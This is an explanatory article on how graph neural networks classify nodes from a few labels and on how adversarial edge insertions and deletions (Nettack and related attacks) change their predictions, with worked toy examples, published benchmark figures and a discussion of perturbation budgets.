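# Semi-supervised node classification on graphs and the adversarial vulnerability of its predictions

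## How a graph neural network labels nodes from a few examples

Semi-supervised node classification is the task of predicting a class for every node of a network when only a few nodes are labelled. The nodes may be scientific papers that need a subject heading, products in an online shop, or bank accounts, a handful of which investigators have confirmed as fraudulent. Labelling a node usually takes a person's time, whereas the connections between nodes and some description of each node are often already recorded. The standard tool for the task is the graph neural network (GNN), a neural network that computes each node's representation from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. Using the neighbours' features allows a GNN to work with very few labels, but it also means that someone can change the predicted class of a node by adding or removing a few connections.

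### Graphs, labels and margins

A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge joins two nodes. In a citation network, the nodes are papers, and an edge joins two papers if one cites the other. Most work ignores which paper did the citing, so the edges have no direction. The best-known example is Cora, a set of 2,708 machine-learning papers with 5,429 citation links, which researchers have used to test semi-supervised node classification for well over a decade.

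Two matrices store the graph and its node features. The adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for every node, with Aᵢⱼ = 1 if an edge joins nodes i and j, and 0 otherwise. The feature matrix X has one row per node. In Cora, each row has 1,433 entries, each recording whether a particular word from a fixed vocabulary occurs in the paper. The degree dᵢ of node i is its number of edges, which equals the sum of row i of A. The average Cora paper has a degree of about four.

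Every paper also belongs to one of seven classes, such as neural networks or genetic algorithms. Labelled nodes are those whose class is available during training, and the rest are unlabelled. "Semi-supervised" means that training uses the labels of the labelled nodes together with the features and edges of all nodes.

Edges help because of homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to share a class. For example, papers mostly cite papers on their own subject. A common measure of homophily is the share of edges that join nodes of the same class. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis on LLM-based Node Classification Algorithms*, report a homophily ratio of 82.5% for Cora. For a network of Reddit users, whose classes are "popular" and "normal", they report 55.5%, not far from the 50% expected if links were random and the two classes were equally large. Under heterophily,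 the opposite tendency, edges mostly join nodes of different classes, as when fraudsters deal mainly with honest customers.

A classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The classification margin of a node is the score of its true class minus the highest score of any other class. If a paper on genetic algorithms gets 0.6 for that class, 0.3 for neural networks and less for everything else, its margin is 0.3. If the top two scores were swapped, the margin would be −0.3. A negative margin means the node is misclassified, while a positive margin measures how far the scores would have to move before that happened.

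### Spreading labels along the edges

The simplest way to exploit homophily needs no neural network. Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, worked out the method that later papers cite as label propagation. Suppose there are two classes, coded 1 and 0. Give every node i a number f(i), hold the numbers of the labelled nodes at their true values, and choose the others so as to minimise the energy

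E(f) = ½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (f(i) − f(j))²

where wᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge between i and j (in a citation network, simply Aᵢⱼ). An edge adds to the energy whenever its two ends have different numbers. At the minimum, the number of each unlabelled node equals the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers. In a chain of four papers whose end points have the labels 1 and 0, for instance, the two papers in between get 2/3 and 1/3.

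There is also a random-walk reading. Start a walker at node i and let it follow edges at random until it reaches a labelled node; f(i) is the probability that this node has label 1. Nor does the method need a training loop. With L for the labelled nodes, U for the unlabelled ones, W for the matrix of edge weights and D for the diagonal matrix of degrees, the solution is

f_U = (D_UU − W_UU)⁻¹ W_UL f_L

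and every node with f above ½ goes into class 1. In practice this threshold tended to put far too many nodes into one class. Zhu and colleagues traced the problem to graphs that reflect the classes poorly, warned that one should not "fully trust" the graph structure, and rescaled the numbers so that the class sizes matched a prior estimate. Their graphs came from measured similarities between images or texts, so each edge was itself a guess. Citations are recorded facts, but nothing guarantees that they follow the classes either.

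Label propagation makes no use of node features once the graph exists. One repair is to train a classifier f on the features and to add a term to its loss that penalises different outputs at the two ends of an edge:

loss = L₀ + λ Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖f(Xᵢ) − f(Xⱼ)‖²

Here L₀ is the error on the labelled nodes, and λ sets the weight given to smoothness along the edges. The second term is called the Laplacian penalty because it can be written compactly using the graph Laplacian, D − A. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) objected that this approach assumes that linked nodes share a class, although an edge may carry other information. The approach also uses the edges only in the loss, so the trained classifier predicts from a node's own features alone.

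### The graph convolutional network

Kipf and Welling built the graph into the model, where earlier methods had used it in the loss. Their graph convolutional network (GCN) starts from the adjacency matrix, and each layer takes a degree-weighted average over a node's neighbours.

Row i of A lists the neighbours of node i but not node i itself, so averaging with A would throw away the node's own features. Adding a self-loop to every node fixes this: Ã = A + I, where I is the identity matrix. Each node now has degree d̃ᵢ = dᵢ + 1. The next step divides every entry by the degrees at both ends:

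Â = D̃^(−1/2) Ã D̃^(−1/2), so that Âᵢⱼ = Ãᵢⱼ / √(d̃ᵢ d̃ⱼ)

where D̃ is the diagonal matrix of the new degrees. Take a paper with two neighbours, so that d̃ = 3. Its own features get the weight 1/3. A neighbour that also has two edges gets 1/3 as well, but a famous paper with 99 edges gets only 1/√300, or about 0.06. A link to a hub therefore counts for little. (The weights in a row need not sum to exactly one, so "average" is a slightly loose word for it.)

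The order of these two operations matters. Kipf and Welling first derived the matrix I + D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2) from the theory of filters on graphs. Its eigenvalues can reach 2, so multiplying by it repeatedly can make the numbers in a deep network explode. Adding the self-loops before normalising avoids this, and it raised accuracy on Cora from 79.2% to 81.5%.

The complete two-layer model is one line:

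Z = softmax( Â ReLU( Â X W₀ ) W₁ )

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out, using the matrix sizes that Kipf and Welling used for Cora. The product Â X replaces each paper's word vector with a weighted average of its own vector and its neighbours'. W₀, a 1,433 × 16 matrix of learned weights, reduces each averaged vector to 16 numbers, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The second Â repeats the weighted averaging on these 16 numbers. W₁, a 16 × 7 matrix, turns the result into seven scores, and softmax rescales the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Row i of Z then holds the class probabilities for paper i. Because the averaging happens twice, this row depends only on the features of papers up to two links away.

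Training adjusts W₀ and W₁ by gradient descent so as to reduce the cross-entropy

L = − Σ ln Z(l, true class of l), with the sum over the labelled nodes l only.

A labelled paper whose true class gets a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to this loss, and one whose true class gets 0.1 adds 2.3. Unlabelled papers add nothing because there is no label to compare the prediction with. The two matrices have 23,040 entries in total, while the Cora training set has 140 labels.

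The unlabelled papers still affect the result. Suppose a labelled paper p cites an unlabelled paper q, which cites another unlabelled paper r. The prediction for p depends on the words in all three papers, so those words also affect how gradient descent changes the weights to lower the loss at p. Unlabelled neighbours also count towards the degrees in Â, which determine the weight of every link. At prediction time, averaging gives an unlabelled paper in a tightly linked group a representation close to those of the group's labelled papers, so the learned weights that suit them also suit it.

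How far information from a few labels spreads in this way depends on the number of layers in the network. Li, Han and Wu (2018), in *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning*, suggest as a rule of thumb that, with τ layers and an average degree of d, the number of labels times d to the power τ should be about the number of nodes. For two layers on Cora, that gives roughly 170 labels, a little more than the usual 140.

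The model predicts a label for every node at every training step, but the loss ignores the predictions on unlabelled nodes. *Graph Transductive Sharpening* (Zaz, Gonzàlez I Català et al., 2026) adds a term that rewards confident predictions on unlabelled nodes and discourages overconfidence on labelled ones. This term raised the accuracy of a well-tuned GCN from 84.5% to 85.7% on Cora and from 72.7% to 75.2% on CiteSeer, another citation network, but made no difference on a third, PubMed. (These results use a different choice of labelled nodes from Kipf and Welling's, so they are not comparable with the 81.5% above.) With the same term, a network without access to the edges improved to only 64.5% on Cora, which suggests that encouraging confident predictions cannot replace the information in the graph.

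### A toy graph

A graph with three nodes and two classes, A and B, is small enough to work through by hand. Each node has a number equal to its score for class A minus its score for class B, so a positive number means class A. The target node, whose true class is A, has the number +0.2. Its only edges connect it to the other two nodes, which have +0.6 each.

Judged by its own features alone, the target falls into class A, but only just. Now apply one round of averaging with fixed weights, one third for the target itself and one third for each neighbour:

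(0.2 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.47

The neighbours have moved the target further into its correct class. Its classification margin, the difference between the two class scores, has more than doubled, from 0.2 to 0.47.

The toy example leaves out the learned weights and, to keep the arithmetic simple, replaces the GCN's Â with a plain mean, which behaves in much the same way. If the two neighbours had no other edges, Â would give the target a weight of 1/3 and each neighbour about 0.41, and the result would be 0.56.

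### What the early experiments found

Kipf and Welling tested the GCN on three citation networks. They reused an existing set of training nodes, with 20 labelled papers per class. They used another 500 labelled papers to choose settings such as the number of hidden units and to decide when to stop training, and measured accuracy on 1,000 more. Cora has seven classes, so its training set has 140 labelled papers, or 5.2% of the nodes. The figures for label propagation come from an earlier paper that used the same split.

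| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Nodes labelled | Network without edges | Label propagation | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 | 5.2% | 55.1% | 68.0% | 81.5% |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 6 | 3.6% | 46.5% | 45.3% | 70.3% |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 0.3% | 71.4% | 63.0% | 79.0% |

The network without edges uses only the words, and label propagation uses only the links. Label propagation is more accurate on Cora but less accurate on PubMed. The GCN uses both words and links and is more accurate than either method on all three datasets. On CiteSeer, it classifies 70% of the papers correctly, while each of the other methods classifies fewer than half correctly.

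In these results, a difference of one or two points between methods can come from the choice of labelled nodes. When Kipf and Welling instead drew the labelled papers at random, the GCN averaged 80.1% on Cora and 67.9% on CiteSeer over ten draws.

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on Cora to isolate the effect of the averaging. A two-layer network without the graph scored 0.56, and inserting Â into both layers, while changing nothing else, raised the score to 0.80. With a single layer, the score rose from 0.53 to 0.71. They attribute the gains to multiplication by Â being a form of Laplacian smoothing, which makes the features of neighbouring nodes more alike. Nodes of one class tend to sit in densely linked clusters, so smoothing makes the features within each cluster more similar and classification easier.

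Too much smoothing makes the classes indistinguishable. Li and colleagues proved that if smoothing is repeated indefinitely, the features of all nodes in a connected part of the graph converge until they differ only by a factor that depends on each node's degree. This over-smoothing is one reason GCNs are shallow. Kipf and Welling got their best results with two or three layers.

Li and colleagues also objected that using 500 labels to choose settings, when only 140 are used for training, defeats the purpose of learning from few labels. In their results, the extra labels made little difference at 20 labels per class, where a GCN scored 80.0% on Cora without them and 80.3% with them. They mattered much more with 0.5% of Cora labelled (about two papers per class), where the GCN scored 42.6% without them and 50.9% with them, while a version of label propagation scored 56.4%. A two-layer GCN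 can spread label information across at most two links, whereas label propagation can spread it across the whole graph.

### New nodes and other architectures

In all of these experiments, the graph used for training already included the papers to be classified, with their words and links but not their classes. This is called the transductive setting. In the inductive setting, the nodes to be classified appear only after training, like a new post on a forum or a new customer of a bank, and the model has to classify them with the weights it already has.

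The GCN began as a transductive method. Nothing in W₀ or W₁ depends on the number of nodes, so one can apply the trained weights to a larger graph, but the survey *Machine Learning on Graphs* (2020) cautions that they may rely strongly on the particular graph used in training. Several other architectures recur in the literature on attacks and defences:

- GraphSAGE, from Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, samples a fixed number of neighbours for each node and learns functions that combine their features, which lets it classify nodes it has never met.
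- GAT, the graph attention network, learns how much weight to give each neighbour from the features at both ends of the edge, where a GCN derives the weight from the degrees.
- APPNP first predicts every node from its own features and then spreads the predictions over many steps, mixing some of the original prediction back in at each step so that distant nodes do not drown it out.
- GPRGNN learns a separate weight for each number of steps, and since a weight can be negative, the model can also cope with heterophily.

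### Where accuracy stands in 2026

Accuracy on the classic citation networks has changed surprisingly little since the results of 2016 to 2018. Podstawski (2026), in *Big Claims, Small Margins*, retrained the GCN on the original splits and got 81.9% on Cora, 70.8% on CiteSeer and 79.2% on PubMed. Wu and colleagues, who ran many methods under one protocol, found 82.3% for both the GCN and GraphSAGE on Cora and 81.3% for GAT. Their best method using a large language model (LLM) reached 84.2%. Adding labels still raises accuracy more than changing the architecture does. With 60% of the nodes labelled, the plain GCN scored 87.4%.

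The features have since improved. Wu and colleagues replaced the word counts with text representations from RoBERTa, a language model of modest size. With these features, a network without the graph scored 73.8% on Cora and a GCN scored 84.6%. The graph still added about eleven points, but that is less than half the gap that Li and colleagues had measured. At least on this dataset, neighbours add less when each node is better described.

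Researchers disagree about whether LLMs help enough to justify the extra computation. Podstawski compared the best LLM-based results from three recent studies with baselines that need little computation, using the same splits on 24 tasks. One baseline, Correct & Smooth, builds on label propagation. It trains a simple classifier on word counts, spreads that classifier's known errors along the edges to correct its other predictions, and then smooths the results. It trailed the LLM-based methods by a median of 2.3 points, and on 15 tasks it came within 3 points of them or did better. The LLM-based methods were significantly ahead on 12 of the 22 tasks where a significance test was possible, and they led by more than ten points on the Reddit network. They can also take much longer to run. Wu and colleagues trained a GCN on PubMed in about five seconds, while one method that has an LLM write an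 explanation for every node took 5.9 hours.

Podstawski also read the code behind several papers and found mistakes large enough to outweigh such differences. One released program for Cora paired the text of one paper with the label of another. A simple text classifier scored 29.1% on the mismatched data and 80.9% on the correctly paired data. Other programs used the test nodes to choose their settings, which inflated accuracy by only 0.3 points on average in one reconstruction. Reported results for the same method on the same split differed by up to 12.5 points between papers.

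Outside the citation networks, the GCN has lost its lead. The newest competitors are graph foundation models, which are pre-trained on many graphs, often synthetic ones, and then classify the nodes of a new graph without further training. *To Learn is to Wander* (2026) reports an average of 60.6% over 26 graphs for a GCN tuned separately on each graph, and 68.2% for its own pre-trained model. *Learning Posterior Predictive Distributions for Node Classification from Synthetic Graph Priors* (2026) reports an average of 71.3% over 23 datasets for a single pre-trained model, also ahead of the GCN. The two averages cover different collections of graphs, so they don't show which pre-trained model is better.

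## Why a few edges can change a predicted class

An image classifier computes each prediction from a single picture, so after training, the only way to change a picture's predicted label is to change that picture. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) pointed out that changing one node in a graph can alter the prediction for another. Their example is a fraudster who hijacks a few accounts and uses them to change how a classifier labels an account the fraudster does not control. They also wrote that nobody could foresee whether basing a prediction on many nodes would make it steadier than one based on a single input, or would let a change at one node spread to many others.

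Both things happen, and we can work out when with fairly simple arithmetic. The arithmetic applies to a trained GCN whose weights stay fixed while only the graph's edges change.

### Which edges can matter

A two-layer GCN's prediction for a node depends only on the node's receptive field, the part of the graph up to two edges away. For a paper with four neighbours that have four edges each, the receptive field contains at most 17 of Cora's 2,708 papers.

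Changing an edge has no effect on the prediction if both ends lie outside the receptive field. If one end is exactly two links from the target and the other is further away, the change alters the degree of the nearer node, and so the weight of its features, but brings in no new features. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) searches for harmful changes with an evolutionary algorithm and leaves out edges beyond the receptive field because they would waste the limited number of changes an attacker can make. An edge inserted at the target is far more useful to an attacker, since it can bring any of the other 2,691 papers into the receptive field.

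### Reading off the effect of an edge

The ReLU between the two layers makes the exact effect of an edge hard to see. Without it, the two weight matrices merge into one, W = W₀W₁, and the scores become

Â² X W

Softmax can go too, because it never changes which class has the highest score. The product XW contains one row of class scores per node, computed from that node's own features. Call it C. The edges play no part in C, so with fixed weights it stays the same whatever an attacker does to the graph. The score of node v for class c is then

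score(v, c) = Σᵤ [Â²]ᵥᵤ Cᵤc

which is a weighted sum of fixed numbers. Changing an edge can only change the weights in this sum, and these depend on nothing but the graph:

[Â²]ᵥᵤ = 1/√(d̃ᵥ d̃ᵤ) × Σₖ 1/d̃ₖ

The sum runs over every node k that is the midpoint of a two-step walk from v to u, counting a self-loop as a step. Zügner and colleagues worked out how each weight changes when one edge is added or removed, and their attack, Nettack, uses this result to rank candidate edges.

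The factor 1/√(d̃ᵥ d̃ᵤ) gives low-degree nodes more influence as new neighbours. Suppose the target has three edges after the insertion and shares no neighbours with the new node. The new node's features then get a weight of 0.17 if it has two edges after the insertion, but only 0.013 if it is a hub with 100. In *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021) found that almost all the harmful edges Nettack inserted into a Facebook network led to people with only one or two links, although the average there is about 77.

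The target's own degree contributes the factor 1/√d̃ᵥ to every term of the sum, so this factor shrinks all the class scores equally and cannot change their order. A low-degree target's predicted class is easy to change because the target has few other neighbours to outweigh a new one. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) observed in *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses* that defences tend to protect low-degree nodes less well.

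The linear formula is an approximation. Akhondzadeh and colleagues show that in the full model, two edge changes that each reduce the error can increase it when made together, so adding up their separate effects can mislead. But the approximation evidently captures most of what matters for an attack, because when Zügner and colleagues chose their changes using the linear model, the full GCN also misclassified nearly all the target nodes.

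### The toy graph under attack

In the toy graph, the target node has the number +0.2, where a positive number means class A, and its two neighbours have +0.6 each. An attacker who wants the target in class B can insert edges to nodes with −1 or delete the existing edges. One round of plain averaging gives these results:

| Change | Average at the target | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.47 | A |
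| Insert one neighbour at −1 | (1.4 − 1) / 4 = 0.10 | A |
| Insert two neighbours at −1 | (1.4 − 2) / 5 = −0.12 | B |
| Delete one neighbour | (0.2 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.40 | A |
| Delete both neighbours | 0.20 | A |

Two insertions flip the class. If the target had started with ten neighbours at +0.6, the sum would be 6.2, and the attacker would need seven insertions. Zügner and colleagues had considered this steadying effect possible, and it grows with the number of neighbours that agree.

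Deletion alone cannot flip this target, because at worst it leaves the node with only its own features, which favour class A. Deletion can flip a node that depends on its neighbours for the right answer. If the target's own number were −0.2, the two neighbours would lift the average to +0.33, and deleting both would drop it back to −0.2. Even then, the attacker has few deletions to choose from, since a Cora paper with four edges offers only four, compared with 2,703 possible insertions.

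Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, compared edge insertions with deletions by training a two-layer GCN and trying every possible single-edge change at each node. At least one insertion changed the predicted class of 79.6% of the nodes on Cora and 84.7% on CiteSeer, while at least one deletion did so for 14.3% and 13.8%. Allowing both kinds of change did not raise the percentages above those for insertions alone, so any node that a deletion could flip could also be flipped by an insertion. One of the Cora papers they flipped had a degree of 12, and every paper within two links of it belonged to the same class as it did.

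These percentages describe a worst case, in which the attacker can test every candidate edge on the trained model. Attackers usually have to choose the edge using a stand-in model. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran seven attack methods, most of which use a stand-in model. A single change altered the predicted class of 13% to 32% of their chosen targets in a GCN on Cora.

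With a few more changes, using the graph can make predictions less accurate than ignoring it. On PubMed, Zhu and colleagues let Nettack change as many edges around each target node as the node originally had. The GCN's accuracy on these nodes fell from 85% to under 6%. A neural network that ignores the edges scored 86% throughout, since edge changes cannot affect it.

### Why unlike neighbours do most harm

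In the weighted sum, a new neighbour lowers the target's margin most if its own scores strongly favour another class. Such a node usually differs from the target in its features too. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found edges to such dissimilar nodes in the output of several attacks. It measured the similarity of two papers as the number of words that occur in both, divided by the number that occur in at least one. For one target paper with three edges, Nettack deleted the link to a paper with a similarity of 0.113 and inserted links to two papers that shared no words with the target.

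Li and colleagues attributed the GCN's accuracy to smoothing. But when an attacker adds an edge between the target and a node from another class, smoothing moves the target's representation towards that node's, which can make the GCN misclassify the target.

Wu and colleagues also explain why changing an edge has more effect than changing a word. Altering one word in a paper affects one entry of its feature vector, and the target's other neighbours can easily mask the difference, whereas inserting an edge affects all the entries at once. Likewise, in the linear formula, a changed word adds or removes one row of W, multiplied by that paper's weight, while a new neighbour adds the sum of the rows for all its words. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, changing features alone generally failed to change the predicted class.

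These attacks often connect nodes with dissimilar features, but they don't have to. The defence GNNGuard gives little weight to edges between dissimilar nodes, and *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) reports that attacks designed against it insert edges between nodes with very similar features. Such edges can work under the linear formula because their effect depends on the new neighbour's class scores. Two papers can share most of their words and still differ in the few that separate one class from another.

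### Changes that do not touch the target

With two layers, an attacker can also change the class of a node without adding or removing any of its edges. If the two neighbours in the toy graph have no other edges, the first round of averaging gives the target 0.47 and each neighbour (0.6 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.40. The second round gives the target the average of these three numbers, 0.42.

If we now link one of the neighbours to a node with −1, that neighbour has (0.6 + 0.2 − 1) / 3 = −0.07 after the first round instead of 0.40, while the target still has 0.47. In the second round, the target's value drops to 0.27. Chen and colleagues call this a cascading failure, in which the neighbour's representation goes wrong first and then distorts the target's.

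An attacker needs more links to change the prediction indirectly. If the new node has no other edges, linking it directly to the target would have lowered the second-round average to 0.13. Two such direct links are enough to flip the class, compared with four indirect links, two at each neighbour. The advantage of indirect links is that the attacker needs no access to the target, as with the hijacked accounts.

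### Outliers or lost homophily?

The arithmetic above shows how an edge changes a prediction. Researchers have proposed two more general explanations for why GCNs are so easy to fool. One is the averaging, and the other is the dependence on homophily.

Chen and colleagues treat the inserted neighbour as an outlier and use a measure from robust statistics called the breakdown point, which is the smallest share of inserted values that can push the result arbitrarily far. For a mean of n values it is 1/(n + 1), the lowest possible, because one inserted value can move the mean any distance if it is extreme enough. For a median it is one half. This also explains why deletion is weak, since removing ordinary values can never push a mean towards infinity. The best evidence for this explanation is an experiment in which Chen and colleagues replaced the weighted mean in a GCN with a median, kept the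 rest of the model the same, and found that the new model was harder to fool.

However, the breakdown point assumes that values can be arbitrarily extreme, whereas a paper has a finite number of words. If values were unlimited, one insertion should be enough however many neighbours a node has. In the toy graph, where no node's value goes below −1, the target with ten neighbours withstands six insertions, so the limits on the features provide some protection that the breakdown point ignores. Using a median would add little protection for the target with two neighbours, which would flip after three insertions instead of two. For nodes with so few neighbours, the small number of values matters about as much as how the model combines them.

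Zhu and colleagues argue that harmful changes work by lowering homophily. They proved this for a simplified case, a linear two-layer model in which every node has the same share h of neighbours from its own class and features that depend only on that class. If h is at least one divided by the number of classes, the share that random links would give, then the target's margin falls only if someone adds a link to a different class or removes a link to the target's own class. However, some changes lower homophily without doing harm.

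The two explanations are hard to tell apart on a citation network, where linking a paper to one from another class both adds an outlier to the average over its neighbors and reduces homophily. They make different predictions on heterophilous graphs, where few edges join nodes of the same class. An inserted edge should still do damage there if the cause is averaging, because the mean is no more robust to outliers, but it should do little if the cause is lost homophily, because there is little homophily to lose.

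For heterophilous graphs, Zhu and colleagues derived a rule that depends on node degrees. If either the target or the new neighbour has few edges, a link to another class still lowers the target's margin. If both have many edges and homophily is low enough, a link to the target's own class lowers it instead. With five classes and a target of degree ten, for example, this reversal requires the new neighbour to have at least seven edges. If it has 20, homophily must also be below about 8%. The reversal makes sense because averaging mixes a well-connected node with its many neighbours, which mostly belong to other classes. Linking the target to such a node mainly adds evidence for those classes, even if the node itself belongs to the target's class.

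They then examined 587 single-edge changes by Nettack that had each lowered the margin of a correctly classified node. All but one were insertions. On Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, every change lowered homophily, as the theory requires, but on two less homophilous graphs, many did not. In the Facebook network, which has two classes and a homophily ratio of 53%, only half the harmful edges joined nodes of different classes, about what chance would give. In a network of patents with a ratio of 13%, 65% of the harmful edges did.

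Zhu and colleagues reconcile these results with their theory by replacing the true classes with those the GCN predicted on the original graph. All 587 changes lowered homophily under that definition. This makes the results fit the theory, but it also makes the explanation much less informative. In the linear model, a new neighbour lowers the margin when its scores favour another class, so it is hardly surprising that the GCN had put the harmful neighbours in another class. A neighbour's true class is a good guide to its scores on a homophilous graph, where the GCN is usually right, but a poor guide elsewhere. The outlier explanation does not depend on true classes, so it extends better to heterophilous graphs.

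A larger comparison fully supports neither explanation. Ngo and colleagues averaged seven attacks over four undefended models and found that a single edge change flipped 34.0% of targets on heterophilous graphs and 27.8% on homophilous ones. With five changes, the order reversed, with 46.9% flipped on heterophilous graphs and 52.2% on homophilous ones. If attacks worked only by destroying homophily, the first change should have flipped fewer targets on the heterophilous graphs. The breakdown point would also predict fewer flips there, because nodes in those graphs have far more neighbours, roughly 30 to 80 on average compared with about four on Cora. Perhaps GCNs classify many heterophilous nodes by such thin margins that one edge is enough to flip them, while the remaining nodes have wider margins and are harder to flip.

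The choice of attack also limits what Zhu and colleagues' experiment can show. Nettack was the second-weakest of the seven attacks on heterophilous graphs. On one of these graphs, Squirrel, a single change by Nettack flipped a GCN's predictions for 2% of its targets, while another attack, FGA, flipped 62%. None of the new neighbours that Nettack used on the Facebook and patent networks had more than five edges, so the experiment left the predicted reversal between well-connected nodes largely untested, and a stronger attack might well exploit it.

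## What counts as a small change to a graph

An attacker who could redraw the whole graph could make the model predict almost any class for a node, so a successful attack means little unless the attacker's changes are limited. For images, the usual limit is that a person should see no difference between the altered picture and the original. This limit is hard to apply to graphs because a person can't visually compare graphs with thousands of nodes, and an edge is either present or absent, so it can't be changed slightly. Researchers have proposed several other limits but disagree about whether any of them is an adequate substitute.

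### The set of permitted graphs

A limit on the attacker's changes defines a perturbation set, which contains the original graph and every altered graph the attacker may produce. A prediction for a node is robust if the model predicts the same class for that node on every graph in the set.

The most common change is an edge flip, which inserts a missing edge or deletes an existing one. An attacker may also change features, for instance by adding a word to a paper, or inject new nodes with their own features and edges. For edge flips and yes-or-no features, Zügner and colleagues use a single budget Δ:

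Σᵤ Σᵢ |X′ᵤᵢ − Xᵤᵢ| + Σᵤ﹤ᵥ |A′ᵤᵥ − Aᵤᵥ| ≤ Δ

Here X′ and A′ are the feature and adjacency matrices after the attack. The first sum counts changed words and the second counts changed edges, so changing a word counts as much as changing an edge, but it helps the attacker less. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (2019), an attack on CiteSeer that could change both did slightly less damage than one of the same size that changed only edges. For features that can take any value, *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) limits how far each entry may move.

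A global budget limits the number of changes in the whole graph, and a local budget limits the number around each node. Nettack attacks one target node at a time, and its budget in the main experiments was the target's degree plus two. Even a small budget allows many different graphs. Each paper in Cora has 2,707 possible edge flips, so there are about 3.3 billion ways to choose three of them.

Zügner and colleagues also specify which nodes the attacker controls, and every change must involve one of them. In a direct attack, the attacker controls the target. In an influencer attack, the attacker controls only other nodes, which in their experiments were five random neighbours of the target. They tested both attacks on Cora-ML, a citation network related to Cora, with 2,810 papers and 7,981 links. A GCN retrained on the altered graph classified 1% of the targets correctly after direct attacks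 and 67% after influencer attacks, compared with 90% before the attacks.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the graph, the model's architecture and its trained weights, and so can test changes on the model itself. A grey-box attacker knows only part of this, typically the graph and some labels but not the weights, and trains a surrogate model to stand in for the real one. A black-box attacker knows neither the architecture nor the weights, but may be able to submit inputs and observe the predictions.

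Researchers use these labels loosely, and one paper's grey-box attacker can know less than another's black-box attacker. Chen and colleagues call their attacker black-box, although it sees the graph and trains a surrogate on it. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (Galli, Venturi and colleagues, 2025) describes a grey-box attacker who knows that the defender uses a GNN but has no training data, cannot see any predictions and does not know how the defender turns network traffic into a graph.

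Many studies assume a well-informed attacker to measure the worst case. Zügner and colleagues tested how much that assumption matters by giving Nettack only the part of the graph nearest the target. Direct attacks still did considerable damage when the attacker saw 10% of the graph, while influencer attacks needed about 75%.

### How a global budget can mislead

A global budget of 5% of the edges can be large compared with the number of edges a typical node has. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that on Cora-ML this budget allows 798 changes, while the average degree is 5.68 and most nodes have fewer than three edges. The figure of 798 seems to count each edge twice, since 5% of 7,981 edges is 399.

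The argument also holds with the lower number. With 399 insertions, an attacker can give three new neighbours to each of 133 papers, or to each of 266 papers if the new edges link the targets to one another. A paper that had two neighbours then has more false neighbours than real ones. When Gosch and colleagues ran attacks with global budgets of 10% and 25%, many of the nodes whose class changed had gained more edges than they started with.

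The LR-BCD attack respects both a global budget for changes to the whole graph and a local budget of half of each node's degree, rounded down. With a global budget of 25%, the accuracy of a GCN on Cora-ML fell from 82.5% to 38.0% without the local budget and to 48.5% with it. With a global budget of 10%, the local budget changed the accuracy by less than two percentage points.

The choice of local budget also matters. If the budget is half a node's degree, rounded down, an attacker can make no changes at a node with one edge, whereas Nettack's budget would permit three.

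### Nettack's two tests

A budget limits how many changes the attacker makes but not which ones. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) calls counting changes alone "definitely not enough". Zügner and colleagues had already required every edge change to pass one test and every feature change to pass another.

The edge test compares the degree distributions of the original and altered graphs. In many real networks, the share of nodes with degree d falls off roughly as d^(−α), a pattern known as a power law. From the n nodes whose degree is at least some minimum d_min, Nettack estimates

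α ≈ 1 + n / Σ ln( dᵢ / (d_min − ½) )

and then computes how well the fitted curve describes those degrees:

ℓ = n ln α + n α ln d_min − (α + 1) Σ ln dᵢ

The paper originally had a plus sign before the last term. Zügner and colleagues corrected it to a minus in an erratum, and fixed the code in December 2021.

Nettack calculates ℓ for the original degrees, for the altered degrees, and for both sets pooled together. The test statistic is

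Λ = 2ℓ(original) + 2ℓ(altered) − 2ℓ(pooled)

Λ is close to zero if one curve describes both graphs about as well as two separate curves. Nettack accepts a change only if Λ stays below 0.004. For two large samples drawn independently from the same distribution, Λ would exceed this value 95% of the time. A conventional significance test would flag a difference only above 3.84, which such samples exceed 5% of the time. Zügner and colleagues chose the stricter threshold because they expected a suspicious defender to prefer false alarms to missed attacks.

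The feature test asks whether a new word fits the words already in a paper. It uses a second graph, in which the nodes are words and an edge joins two words that occur together in at least one paper. A random walker starts at one of the paper's existing words, chosen at random, and takes one step. Nettack may add word i to paper u only if the walker reaches i with a high enough probability:

p(i | Sᵤ) = (1/|Sᵤ|) Σⱼ Eᵢⱼ / dⱼ > σ, with the sum over the words j in Sᵤ

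Sᵤ is the set of words in the paper, Eᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j have occurred together, and dⱼ is the number of words that have occurred with j. The threshold σ is half the largest possible value of p. Suppose a paper contains two specialised words, with dⱼ of 10 and 20, and a common word with dⱼ of 500. The largest possible value of p is (0.1 + 0.05 + 0.002)/3 = 0.051, so σ is 0.025. A new word that has occurred with both specialised words has a p of 0.05 and passes, while one that has occurred only with the common word has a p of 0.0007 and fails. Deleting a word is always allowed, because it creates no new combination of words.

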